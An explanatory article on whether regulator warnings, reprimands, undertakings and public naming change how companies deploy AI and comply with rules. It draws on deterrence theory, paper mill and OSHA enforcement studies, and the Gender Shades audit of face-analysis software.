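# Do regulator warnings and voluntary undertakings change how companies deploy AI?

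## How regulators enforce without fines

Soft enforcement is action against a suspected or proven breach of the law that imposes no fine, ban or loss of licence. A regulator can write to the company, criticise it publicly, accept a promise to do better, or check on it later. Inspectors of coal mines and nursing homes have long worked this way, and regulators now do the same with deployers of artificial intelligence (AI). Deployers are organisations that use an AI system or offer one to the public, including developers that run their own chatbots.

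In 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, formally warned a British company behind three "nudify" services, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The services drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. In November the company restricted access for Australian users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued enforcement action against technology company responsible for AI generated*. eSafety had not fined the company but had threatened to seek up to A$49.5 million, according to Comms Room's *AI nudify websites face enforcement under Australia's Online Safety Act*. The following year, a second nudify provider, in Argentina, did not answer an informal approach from eSafety. eSafety then issued a formal direction with a 14-day deadline and the same maximum penalty (Medianet, 2026). Because both companies faced a possible penalty, neither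 case shows what a warning does by itself.

### The tools

A warning letter is a notice that an organisation's conduct appears unlawful and should change, usually by a set date. It is not binding, and its meaning varies between regulators. In *Warning letters*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described its letters as "not accusations of wrongdoing" and said it would not identify the recipients. A formal warning under eSafety's *Compliance and Enforcement Policy* (2024), by contrast, records an actual breach. Ignoring it carries no penalty, but eSafety may count the warning against the company later. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, uses warnings for plans that an organisation has not yet carried out. Under the ICO's draft *Data Protection Enforcement Procedural Guidance* (2025), a warning does not prohibit the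 organisation from going ahead. If it does and breaks the law, the ICO may treat the ignored warning as an aggravating factor when deciding whether to fine it and how much.

A reprimand is a formal finding by a data protection regulator that an organisation broke the law. It carries no fine and does not oblige the organisation to do anything. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) usually publishes its reprimands and may add recommendations, which the organisation can decline. If the organisation does not fix the problem, the ICO can take that into account in later action, including when it sets the size of a fine.

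An undertaking is a promise to a regulator or court to change conduct, usually to end a case. Italian authorities call these commitments, and some US states call them assurances of voluntary compliance. eSafety can suggest an undertaking but cannot demand one. Once eSafety accepts an undertaking, a court can enforce it, and the company can withdraw only with eSafety's written consent. If the company breaks the undertaking, the court can order it to comply, to hand over as much as it gained from the breach, and to compensate anyone who suffered a loss because of it. Roblox, which runs a gaming platform, gave an undertaking in August 2026. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists the subjects it covers, including tools to stop adults contacting children under 16 without a parent's consent.

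A cure period is a fixed time in which a notified organisation can correct a breach and avoid a penalty. It mainly restrains the regulator. Under Texas's privacy law, the attorney general must write to a company at least 30 days before suing, and may not sue if the company fixes the violation in that time and confirms it in writing (Public.Law, *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.154*). A company that misses the deadline or breaks its written statement faces up to $7,500 per violation (Public.Law, *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.155*). The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives deployers 60 days, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The National Law Review reports that penalties under the act range from $10,000 to $200,000, with up to $40,000 more for each day a violation continues.

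In a follow-up audit, the regulator or an outsider checks whether an organisation made and kept a change that it promised or the regulator required. An audit can reveal a broken promise but can't fix it. The regulator's powers determine whether an organisation can refuse one. The ICO can issue an assessment notice, which the law firm RPC's summary, *ICO consults on revised data protection enforcement procedural guidance*, describes as a power to assess compliance directly. If the organisation ignores the notice, the ICO can ask a judge for a warrant to enter and inspect its premises.

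Public naming means publishing an organisation's identity along with what it did wrong. The organisation can ignore this without legal penalty. eSafety can publish a statement about a service if abusive or illegal material has appeared on it at least twice in 12 months, against the service's own terms of use, and it acknowledges that people call this a "name and shame" power. But in four of the seven cases on its list of enforcement actions from August 2025 to November 2026, eSafety withheld the service's name "on public safety grounds", presumably because publicity would send people to the service.

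An enforcement notice, the strictest of these tools, is a binding order to do or stop something. It carries no immediate fine, but disobeying it can lead to one. eSafety's direction to the Argentine provider was an order of this type.

### What a letter can change

A measure with no penalty can still change an organisation's behaviour. The organisation may learn about a rule, worry about its reputation, or come to think a sanction is more likely to follow.

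Ignorance of the law is common enough that the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, puts "failure to understand the law" first in its list of compliance failures, ahead of failures of deterrence. When ignorance is the only problem, the regulator only needs to send a letter.

Reputation matters to companies beyond its effect on profits. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on interviews with executives of large corporations that had been through scandals. Few of these companies had suffered much financially, yet the executives cared deeply about their own reputations and their companies'. The owner of an anonymous nudify site has much less reputation to lose than these executives and companies did.

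The remaining route, the perceived chance of a sanction, is the one economists have studied most, and it can be put as a formula. An organisation breaks a rule when

G > p × S + R

Here G is what the organisation gains by breaking the rule, p is the probability it assigns to a sanction, S is the size of that sanction, and R is the reputational loss it expects. For a company that has just received a letter, S is the size of the fallback sanction, the harsher measure the regulator can use if the company ignores the letter.

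Suppose a company saves $300,000 by running a chatbot without the age checks that the law requires. It estimates a 2 per cent chance of a $5 million fine and expects $50,000 of damage to its reputation. The expected cost of breaking the rule is 0.02 × $5,000,000 + $50,000, or $150,000, which is less than the saving, so the company carries on. It then receives a warning letter, learns that the regulator has noticed it, and raises its estimate of the chance of a fine to 10 per cent. The expected cost rises to $550,000 even though the fine is the same, so the company installs the checks. It would install them at any estimate above 5 per cent.

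If the regulator cannot impose a fine, S is zero, so p × S is zero however alarming the letter is. The company then carries on, because complying would cost $300,000 and the expected damage to its reputation is only $50,000. The letter can only change that decision by giving the company new information or by increasing the reputational damage. This company already had the information, and the expected damage would have to grow more than sixfold. Publishing the letter might increase it that much for a well-known company.

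The arithmetic also applies to lasting compliance, meaning compliance that is still in place when someone checks again long after the regulator's attention has moved on. If the regulator goes quiet and the company's estimate falls below 5 per cent, the company is again tempted not to comply, and how strongly depends on what it would save. If most of the $300,000 was the one-time cost of building the checks, switching them off later saves little. If the checks cost money every month or drive customers away, the company has a continuing reason to drop them.

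Specific deterrence is the effect of enforcement on the organisation it targets, and general deterrence is its effect on other organisations that learn of it. eSafety said its nudify warning would deter other AI and technology companies, which is general deterrence. A private letter cannot have this effect because other organisations don't learn of it. A cure period may weaken general deterrence, because a company that can count on 60 days' notice before any penalty can delay compliance, keep the gain, and still avoid a fine by complying if the regulator writes.

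### Persuasion with a threat behind it

The main theoretical case for soft measures is responsive regulation, which Ayres and Braithwaite set out in their 1992 book. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls it arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years. The regulator starts with persuasion. If that fails, it escalates step by step to a warning letter, a civil fine, prosecution, suspension of the company's licence, and finally revocation. Ayres and Braithwaite draw this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the base. The regulator also has to forgive companies and lift the pressure once they comply.

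Regulators have several reasons to try persuasion before punishment. Persuasion takes few resources, whereas mine inspectors who prosecute first will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment encourages companies to look for loopholes and regulators to close them with ever more specific rules, which cannot keep up in industries where technology changes quickly. Managers who consider themselves responsible also resent an inspector who assumes the worst, and may stop cooperating.

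Regulators still need penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who concluded from his time at the US Office of Price Administration in the Second World War that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. He thought the other 75 per cent would probably obey too, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that persuasion is less likely to work if regulators lose their most severe penalties. They are just as wary of a regulator that has only one, very severe penalty. An agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air will almost never dare to use it, and the stations know that.

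The book offers limited evidence for its theory. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that had huge powers but hardly ever used them and regulated mostly by talking. However, Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals better than the rest.

The rival view, which descends from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment, is that companies comply because penalties are credible. On this view, a letter matters only if it changes a company's estimate of p, and a letter from a regulator with a record of bluffing does not. Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes fits this view poorly. He went out with inspectors in places that never prosecuted anyone, and quite often saw profit-making homes agree to expensive changes because the law required them, or because an inspector had convinced the managers that residents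 would benefit. The formula gives managers little reason to do so when S is zero. But agreeing in front of an inspector is easier than spending the money, nursing home managers see the people they would be harming every day, and Braithwaite did not estimate how common such managers were. How many AI deployers resemble them is an open question, and much of the case for soft enforcement without a fallback sanction depends on the answer.

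### When a fine becomes a price

Fines can backfire too. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks, they only counted late pick-ups. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) per child for delays of ten minutes or more, while the other four did not. The six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each before the fine and about 16 while it applied. They dropped the fine in week 17, and averaged nearly 19 over the last four weeks. The four comparison centres went from 10 a week to about 8.

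Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and do not choose between them. Parents may have stopped feeling guilty because they were now paying for a service. Or they may have learned that the penalty for lateness was milder than they had feared. The original contract gave no consequence for lateness, so a cautious parent could imagine a bad one, such as the centre expelling the child. The fine gave parents reason to believe that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. In the formula's terms, it made a sanction certain and reduced S. If the second explanation is right, it also applies to letters, because a company that ignores one and hears nothing more learns that the regulator will probably do little.

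Gneezy and Rustichini's finding is about small fines, and they accept that a large enough one would reduce lateness. A French town later got the opposite result with a better design. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) examines Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which used to send every late parent a letter calling them to order. In January 2013 it began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres. The town first consulted parents and explained the trouble that lateness caused staff. It scaled the fine to the length of the delay and the parents' income, and would exclude a child only as a last resort. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. Lateness was already rare under the letters, at roughly 0.6 per cent of pick-ups, so the fines were acting on parents whom the letters had failed to deter. Because the town changed several things at once,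 nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the fines themselves.

### Reading the evidence

Four questions decide how much a case can prove.

- Was there a comparison group? Companies change their products all the time, and some would have stopped without a letter.
- Who measured compliance? A regulator reporting on its own success, or a company on its own obedience, has an interest in the answer.
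- How long afterwards did they look? Compliance in the month after a letter may be gone in a year.
- Did the harmful conduct change, or only the paperwork? A deployer can publish a new policy and leave its system as it was.

The Haifa study is strong evidence because it used random assignment and measured the conduct directly, although it followed parents for only four weeks after the fine ended. The British nudify company's retreat is weak evidence. The company did change its conduct, but there was no comparison group, and Australians could turn to other services. The Argentine provider was getting nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month by March 2026.

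Comparisons between soft measures and fines are also subject to selection bias, because regulators do not assign sanctions at random. The ICO generally gives reprimands for less serious infringements, and the circumstances it lists include the infringement having already stopped. eSafety considers a formal warning suitable where the breach is fairly minor and the company has already corrected it. Many companies that look compliant after a soft measure will therefore have been compliant before they received it.

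Reprimands can look more effective than fines if more of the reprimanded companies had already fixed the fault. Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 reprimanded companies had done so before the reprimand, compared with 30 of 100 fined companies before the fine. A year later, 85 of the reprimanded companies and 60 of the fined companies comply. If none of the early fixers relapsed, reprimands brought 5 of the remaining 20 companies into compliance (25 per cent), while fines brought 30 of the remaining 70 into compliance (43 per cent).

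A regulator that follows the pyramid creates this bias because it fines the companies that ignored its letters. The bias can also run the other way, for instance if regulators reserve fines for large companies that have the staff to fix a fault quickly. For a fair comparison, something unrelated to the seriousness of the case must have determined whether an organisation got a letter or a fine, such as a lottery or a change of policy on a known date.

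## Fines and formal notices at American paper mills

Regulators hardly ever choose at random who gets a letter and who gets a fine, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary enforcement records. The records for American paper mills are unusually full because every large mill had to measure the pollution in its waste water and report it each month. Researchers can therefore see whether a mill broke its limits even when nobody inspected or punished it.

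*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) used these reports to compare fines with formal notices. It followed 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996, in 23 regulatory jurisdictions, 15 run by state agencies and eight by regional offices of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The study tracked two pollutants that all such mills discharge: suspended solids, and organic matter that uses up the oxygen in rivers. Ninety-nine mills broke a limit at least once, committing 423 violations in all. The regulators responded with 24 fines, averaging $48,000, and 44 formal actions that cost the mill no money.

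### Separating a mill's response from its neighbours'

To separate specific from general deterrence, Shimshack and Ward used two yes-or-no variables for each mill in each month. One recorded whether the regulator had fined any mill in its jurisdiction in the past 12 months, and the other whether it had fined this particular mill. A fined mill has a yes for both, while its neighbours have a yes only for the first. The first variable therefore measures the response that all the mills share, which Shimshack and Ward attribute to the regulator's reputation, and the second measures any additional response by the fined mill. They also included the same pair of variables for fines 13 to 24 months old, and matching counts of formal notices.

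They also had to deal with selection bias, because regulators concentrate on the mills that pollute most. They did this mainly by controlling for each mill's average record over the whole period, so that the estimates depended on changes over time and not on differences between mills. Without this correction, mills that had received a formal notice were significantly more likely to break their limits in the following year, as if notices caused pollution. With the full set of controls, that association was no longer distinguishable from chance.

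One additional fine cut the violation rate across the state by about two thirds in the following year. The response shared by all mills in the state accounted for a fall of 64 per cent. Adding the fined mill's own extra response brought the total to only 67 per cent, and the extra was not statistically significant. In a simple comparison without a statistical model, violation rates were 62 per cent lower in the year after a fine than in other years.

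In terms of the deterrence condition, a fine on one mill raised the perceived chance of a sanction for every mill nearby. The average jurisdiction had about nine mills, so a researcher who followed only the fined one would miss most of the benefit. Comparing the fined mill with its neighbours would be even more misleading, because the neighbours improved almost as much and the fine would appear to have had almost no effect.

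The size of the fines seems to have mattered much less than their existence. Raising fines by 10 per cent reduced violations by only about 1 per cent. The effect of fines also faded, and in the second year the estimated reduction in violations was 27 per cent, with a margin of error wide enough to include no reduction.

Formal notices had no detected effect in either year on the mills that received them or on the other mills. Two of the four estimates pointed towards fewer violations and two towards more.

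### How far the finding on notices reaches

The null result for formal notices could hide a small effect, but the published estimates are precise enough to rule out a large one. Given the margin of error, a notice could have cut violations in the first year by roughly less than a tenth across a state, and by perhaps a fifth at the mill that received it. Notices reduced violations far less than fines did.

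The category was narrower than "soft enforcement", however, because it included only actions that the EPA's database classed as formal, most commonly administrative orders, notices of noncompliance and consent orders. An administrative order resembles an enforcement notice, and a consent order resembles an undertaking. Regulators also telephoned mills and sent informal letters, but Shimshack and Ward did not test their effects.

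The mills also had little to learn from a notice beyond how seriously the regulator took the violation. Each had a permit stating its limits in figures, and each had usually reported the violation itself. A company that has never heard of a rule, or doesn't know that its product breaks one, might respond quite differently.

Eighteen regulators issued formal notices during the nine years, but only eight fined anyone for these pollutants. Mills therefore had little reason to take notices from at least ten of the regulators seriously. Shimshack and Ward estimated a single average effect for all notices, so their result can't show whether a notice works when it comes from a regulator known to fine, as Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of escalating enforcement would predict.

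The estimate for fines is based on only 24 fines, and it assumes that the mills reported their violations honestly. If fines frightened managers into hiding violations, the fines would look more effective than they were. There are good reasons to doubt that this happened on a large scale. Employees could go to jail for falsifying a report, and reported violations were not significantly more common when an inspector was present, even in the year after a fine. But inspectors had to discuss each visit with the managers beforehand, so this comparison would not reveal a mill that under-reported its pollution and cleaned up for the inspection.

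### Fining firms that rarely offend

Shimshack and Ward later used far more data in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (2018), which covers 1,001 large industrial plants, including chemical, metal and paper plants, in 29 states between 2000 and 2006. They counted only serious violations, such as repeatedly exceeding a limit by more than 40 per cent, and recorded 341 fines. Recent fines on other plants in the same state again predicted how harshly the regulator would treat a plant's next violation, and plants committed fewer violations when the expected fine was higher. The evidence for the reputation effect therefore does not rest only on the 24 fines in the earlier study.

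This time the researchers asked where one more unit of punishment would prevent the most violations. They called a plant a frequent violator if it had at least four months of serious violations over about seven years. Regulators treated these plants more harshly.

| | Frequent violators | Infrequent violators |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plants | about 20% | about 80% |
| Chance of a serious violation in a given month | 13.07% | 0.41% |
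| Average fine per violation, including violations that drew no fine | $3,076 | $498 |
| Extra fines needed to prevent one violation | about $32,000 | about $3,000 |

The last row follows from the others and from an estimate of how strongly each group responds to fines. Let F be the average fine per violation, V the monthly chance of a violation, and r the fall in that chance for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of F. When a regulator raises F, it collects more from every violation that still happens but nothing from the violations it prevents. The extra fines it must impose to prevent one violation come to

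F × (V / r − 1)

For frequent violators, r is 0.0115, which gives 3,076 × (0.1307 / 0.0115 − 1), or about $32,000. For infrequent violators, r is 0.00059, which gives 498 × (0.0041 / 0.00059 − 1), or about $3,000. So the same amount of punishment prevents more than ten times as many violations when the regulator directs it at infrequent violators.

A regulator can keep a threat of higher fines credible with less work when it threatens infrequent violators. A hundred frequent violators commit about 157 serious violations a year, and the regulator must keep imposing the fines it threatened, each of which takes staff time, negotiation and sometimes a court case. A hundred infrequent violators commit about five, so the regulator can threaten them just as firmly and seldom has to act. Infrequent violators are not easier to deter, since frequent violators cut their violations by more in absolute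 terms for the same percentage rise in the expected fine.

The finding casts doubt on the common practice of sending first offenders a letter instead of a fine, because it implies that fining them is a regulator's cheapest way to deter violations. But Shimshack and Ward do not recommend fining occasional offenders as much as habitual ones. They did not consider fairness, had no direct figures for what fines cost regulators, and assumed that this cost rises in proportion to the fine. Their result concerns small changes to existing practice.

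Research on air pollution gives more support to escalating penalties. The EPA exposes repeat offenders to high fines and designates some plants "high priority violators". *Escalation of Scrutiny*, in the American Economic Review, models when plants invest in cleaner equipment and estimates that abolishing this escalation would increase the damage from pollution. The paper estimates damage, whereas Shimshack and Ward counted violations, so both results can be right. It also found that the designation was a burden on most plants, so a formal status can evidently hurt a company even with no fine attached, at least when larger fines may follow.

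### Other industries

The closest comparison is workplace safety. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) assessed 43 studies. The Institute for Work & Health, the Canadian research body that led the review, reported strong evidence in *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries* that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without penalties do not. This matches the findings from the paper mills, although a later review reports that Tompa and colleagues graded the evidence on inspections without penalties as only moderate to limited.

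Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) reached a more cautious conclusion in a stricter review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*. They found that inspections reduced injuries in the long term but considered the effect of fines uncertain, and they graded the evidence as low or very low quality. The two reviews covered different studies and used different grading methods, so the disagreement is partly about how much to trust research without random assignment.

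Workplace studies also give less support to the idea that fining one company deters others nearby. An earlier Institute for Work & Health review found strong evidence that actual penalties reduce injuries, but only limited to mixed evidence that the threat of inspections and penalties does. Differences in detection may explain this. Paper mills reported their own violations, so a mill was unsure only whether the regulator would punish them, and a fine on a nearby mill helped it judge that. An employer that no inspector has visited can reasonably expect a hazard to go unnoticed, even if a nearby factory has been fined. Most AI deployers are more like that employer than the mill, since they do not send a regulator monthly figures on their violations.

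The newest synthesis, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026), pooled the suitable studies and found a 25 per cent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, although individual results varied very widely. In the studies reviewed, only high penalties made enforcement more effective, whereas the paper mills responded to fines of ordinary size.

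Schubert and colleagues also report that inspections ending in an order reduced injuries and improved safety measures more than inspections without one. This seems to conflict with the finding that administrative orders had no detectable effect at the mills. The difference may be because a safety inspector can point out a hazard the employer had overlooked, while mill operators already knew their own discharge figures.

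In another of the studies they cover, American companies that had committed safety violations in one state later committed fewer there but more in other states. A regulator's reputation may therefore deter violations only within its own jurisdiction, which matters for AI services that operate under dozens of regulators.

Reviews of corporate crime more broadly find much weaker effects. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of legal measures against corporate offending, from pollution to price-fixing, and found no consistent deterrent effect from punitive sanctions such as fines and prosecutions. Of the 25 average effects it calculated across all types of measure, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Studies with weaker designs tended to find stronger effects. The paper mill results may also be overstated,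 because regulators did not assign those fines at random.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Many of the studies that Simpson and colleagues pooled compared companies at a single point in time. Because regulators punish the worst offenders most, such comparisons can make punishment look useless or even harmful. Formal notices looked that way in Shimshack and Ward's uncorrected figures. Shimshack and Ward also say that earlier research on environmental enforcement looked only at the punished plant, where they themselves found almost no separate effect.

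Simpson and colleagues found too few studies of non-punitive actions, including warning letters and cease-and-desist orders, to calculate a meaningful average effect. Research on penalties is also scarce in workplace safety. *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*, a map of the available research, lists 21 studies of inspections, 12 of information, guidance and consulting, and only five of sanctions.

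### Evidence for cooperation

A later paper by the same team, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), analysed 58 studies and concluded that regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element may substantially reduce corporate offending. Only combinations of measures consistently deterred both individuals and companies, a finding the team connects to responsive regulation.

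That connection is loose, because the category in the 2014 review covered any study that had merged several measures into one variable. A survey that added together people's fear of prosecution and their fear of inspection would qualify, though it would be weak evidence about a regulator that writes to companies before fining them. The effects were also small, with correlations of about 0.1.

The evidence is better for inspections that come with advice. Schubert and colleagues cite two studies in which employers adopted more safety measures when a consultation session for managers followed the inspection. In an American study they describe, inspections combined with consultation visits were associated with fewer deaths at work, but higher average penalties were not. This advice takes far more effort than a letter, because an official has to visit the workplace, find out what is wrong and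 explain to the managers how to fix it.

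## Public naming of unsafe workplaces and biased face-analysis software

When a regulator fined one paper mill, other mills in the state cut their violations too, presumably because their managers heard about the fine. News of enforcement spreads less easily in most industries. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in much of the United States. OSHA and its state counterparts cover about 8 million workplaces and inspect fewer than one in a hundred each year, so an employer may never learn that OSHA has penalised a nearby company.

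In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent each release to local newspapers and trade publications, with the employer's name, the violations and the penalties. David Michaels, who ran OSHA from 2009 to 2017, called this "regulation by shaming". One release from spring 2009 described missing guardrails and improper wiring at a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, which OSHA had penalised $73,275. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

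### Workplaces on either side of the cutoff

OSHA publicised only the worst cases, roughly the top 1 per cent of inspections by penalty, so simply comparing those employers with the rest would be misleading. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the Duke University economist Matthew Johnson instead compared the effects of inspections with penalties just above and just below the cutoff for publicity. A factory penalised $41,000 is probably much like one penalised $39,000, because the exact sum depends partly on the inspector and what she happened to check. But OSHA was much more likely to issue a press release about the first factory. If workplaces near it later have fewer violations than workplaces near the second, publicity is the likely reason, since the two penalties were almost the same.

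The method fails if anyone can manipulate which side of the cutoff a penalty falls on. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to bargain for a penalty just below it, and penalties did not bunch on either side. Johnson's earlier draft, *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), also repeated the analysis with invented cutoffs and found no effect at any of them.

OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely. According to Johnson's *Online Appendix*, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. The raw difference between the two groups of neighbours therefore understates what a release did. Near a workplace just above the cutoff, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 km. An extra release had gone out in only 24 of every 100 such cases, so the effect of each release was about

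0.40 / 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

The average without a release was 2.3, so this is a fall of 73 per cent. The margin of error is wide, ranging from a fall of about a fifth of violations to all of them.

Many inspections follow an accident or a complaint, so if publicity changed which workplaces had accidents, it would also change which ones OSHA inspected. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis with inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, and the fall in penalties was about the same size, though less certain.

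Serious accidents also fell, which suggests that employers removed real hazards rather than just tidying up for inspectors. The direction of this result is more credible than its size, which is hard to believe. The 2017 draft reports 47 per cent fewer serious accidents near workplaces just above the cutoff. Scaling this figure up to account for the loose use of the rule, as with violations, would mean that a release prevented more accidents than the area would otherwise have had.

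The effect weakened with distance. Violations fell by 73 per cent within 5 km, by about 37 per cent within 10 km and by 30 per cent within 50 km. Employers in other industries did not respond at any distance. The reduction was about as large in the third year after a penalty as in the first six months, whereas the effect of a fine on paper mills had shrunk by the second year. Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before Michaels, said in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* that he did not expect a press release to have a long-term effect. Johnson's figures are evidence against this for the first three years, but OSHA kept issuing releases throughout that period, so the figures do not show how long employers would have stayed careful if it had stopped.

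Johnson's best-known estimate is that one press release prevented as many violations as 210 inspections. He started from the roughly 311 inspections that OSHA carries out in the same industry within 50 km in the three years after a release. The release reduced the violations found at those inspections by about 30 per cent. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by up to 48 per cent. With these rounded figures, one release was equivalent to 311 × 0.30 / 0.48, or about 194 inspections, which is close to the published number.

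The result depends heavily on which workplaces and effects are counted. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 km and estimated that one press release was equivalent to 40 inspections. Both versions count the release's effect on neighbours but count an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. If neighbours also hear about inspections, the comparison overstates the release's relative effect. OSHA also had to carry out an inspection before it could write the release.

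### What employers feared

In the deterrence formula, a press release could raise p, an employer's estimate of the chance of a sanction, or R, the reputational loss it expects. Johnson argues that releases work mainly through R, and in particular through employers' fear of how workers will react. Workers who read that their employer tolerates hazards can demand better conditions, ask for higher pay or leave, and unions make those demands harder to ignore. A release cut violations within 10 km by about 75 per cent in areas where unions were relatively common, but had no effect where they were rare. Johnson found the same contrast between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by allowing workers to benefit from a union agreement without paying dues. If employers had merely learned that OSHA imposes large fines, they should have responded whether unions were strong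 or weak.

This evidence is suggestive, because areas with strong unions differ from others in many ways. For example, workers there may be more willing to complain to OSHA, and a complaint can trigger an inspection. A press release would then raise p more in those areas too. Weak evidence also suggests that employers used the releases to learn what OSHA was looking for. Near workplaces just above the cutoff, violations of the rules OSHA had just enforced were 25 per cent lower, and other violations were 15 per cent lower.

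Other companies may also have reacted to the news. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations. It also reports that company lawyers told Michaels their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about paying the fine. Michaels's account is second-hand and he was the policy's main champion, but it is plausible because the law kept OSHA's fines low.

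All of these press releases announced large penalties. Employers just below the cutoff faced almost the same penalty without the publicity, so Johnson's comparison isolates the effect of publicising a fine. It can't show what would happen if a regulator publicised a violation without imposing a fine. A neighbour who reads about a $41,000 penalty learns that the company has a safety problem and that OSHA punishes such problems, but a regulator without the power to fine can only tell people about the problem.

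The evidence about the publicised employers themselves is weaker. They had fewer violations when inspectors returned, but this finding is based on only 468 later inspections, and the drop was no longer statistically significant when Johnson left out visits prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents. As with the paper mills, most of the measurable benefit came from companies that the regulator had not punished. Foulke also noted that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a small total penalty would never have appeared in a press release.

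The policy was also easy to abandon. The Trump administration dropped it in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). OSHA issued no press releases for about a month after the inauguration, and ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers* notes that the first new one celebrated a safety partnership with a construction trade group. OSHA's parent department, the US Department of Labor, has since publicised large penalties again. In September 2025 it named a Florida roofing contractor facing more than $700,000 in fines (US Department of Labor, 2025).

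### Gender Shades

The best-known case of public naming in AI involved no regulator and no fine. For a study called Gender Shades, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software in May 2017 that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold this software to developers to build into their own applications. Buolamwini and Gebru used photographs of members of parliament, chosen so that women and people with darker skin each made up nearly half. In some widely used collections of test photographs, as few as 5 per cent of the faces were darker-skinned. The software was about 99 per cent accurate for lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women.

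The researchers borrowed their disclosure method from computer security, where people who find a flaw tell the company privately before they publish it. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper that named none of them, and the date the findings would become public. The New York Times named the companies on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented the full results at a conference two weeks later.

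IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. IBM's release came only two weeks after the newspaper article, so the company had probably begun work before anyone named it in public. If so, the threat of publicity caused some of the effect that people usually credit to publicity itself. The notice resembled a warning letter with a deadline, and publication was the fallback sanction.

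Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 and added Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. The three original companies had all improved most on darker-skinned women, cutting their error rates for that group by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for the same group was 31.37 per cent and Kairos's was 22.50 per cent. The table gives the difference between each company's error rates for its worst-served and best-served groups.

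| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

The main weakness is that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, which is why two cells are empty. Their software may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The researchers also did not choose the two companies at random. They added Amazon after learning that it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed Gender Shades. Kairos clearly knew about the publicity, since its chief executive had written an article about the problem, but its software still failed on more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

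Even so, it seems unlikely that the three named companies would have made these changes without being named. All three released new versions within about six months, with the largest improvements where the audit had found the worst errors. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon also released a new version in response to being named in the 2019 paper.

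### Did the improvement last?

Companies that know how an outsider will test them can improve their scores without improving the product much. Buolamwini and Gebru had not shared their photographs with the companies, but their paper contained enough detail for anyone to assemble a similar set. IBM assembled one and announced an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women. A regulator that accepted this figure would have thought the problem nearly solved, but the repeat audit found an error rate of 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident, whereas the auditors counted every answer.

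*Saving Face* is somewhat reassuring because it used a different collection of photographs. On gender classification, Amazon and Microsoft had clearly smaller disparities than Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited for that task. Clarifai also had no earlier measurement, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one with Amazon and Kairos.

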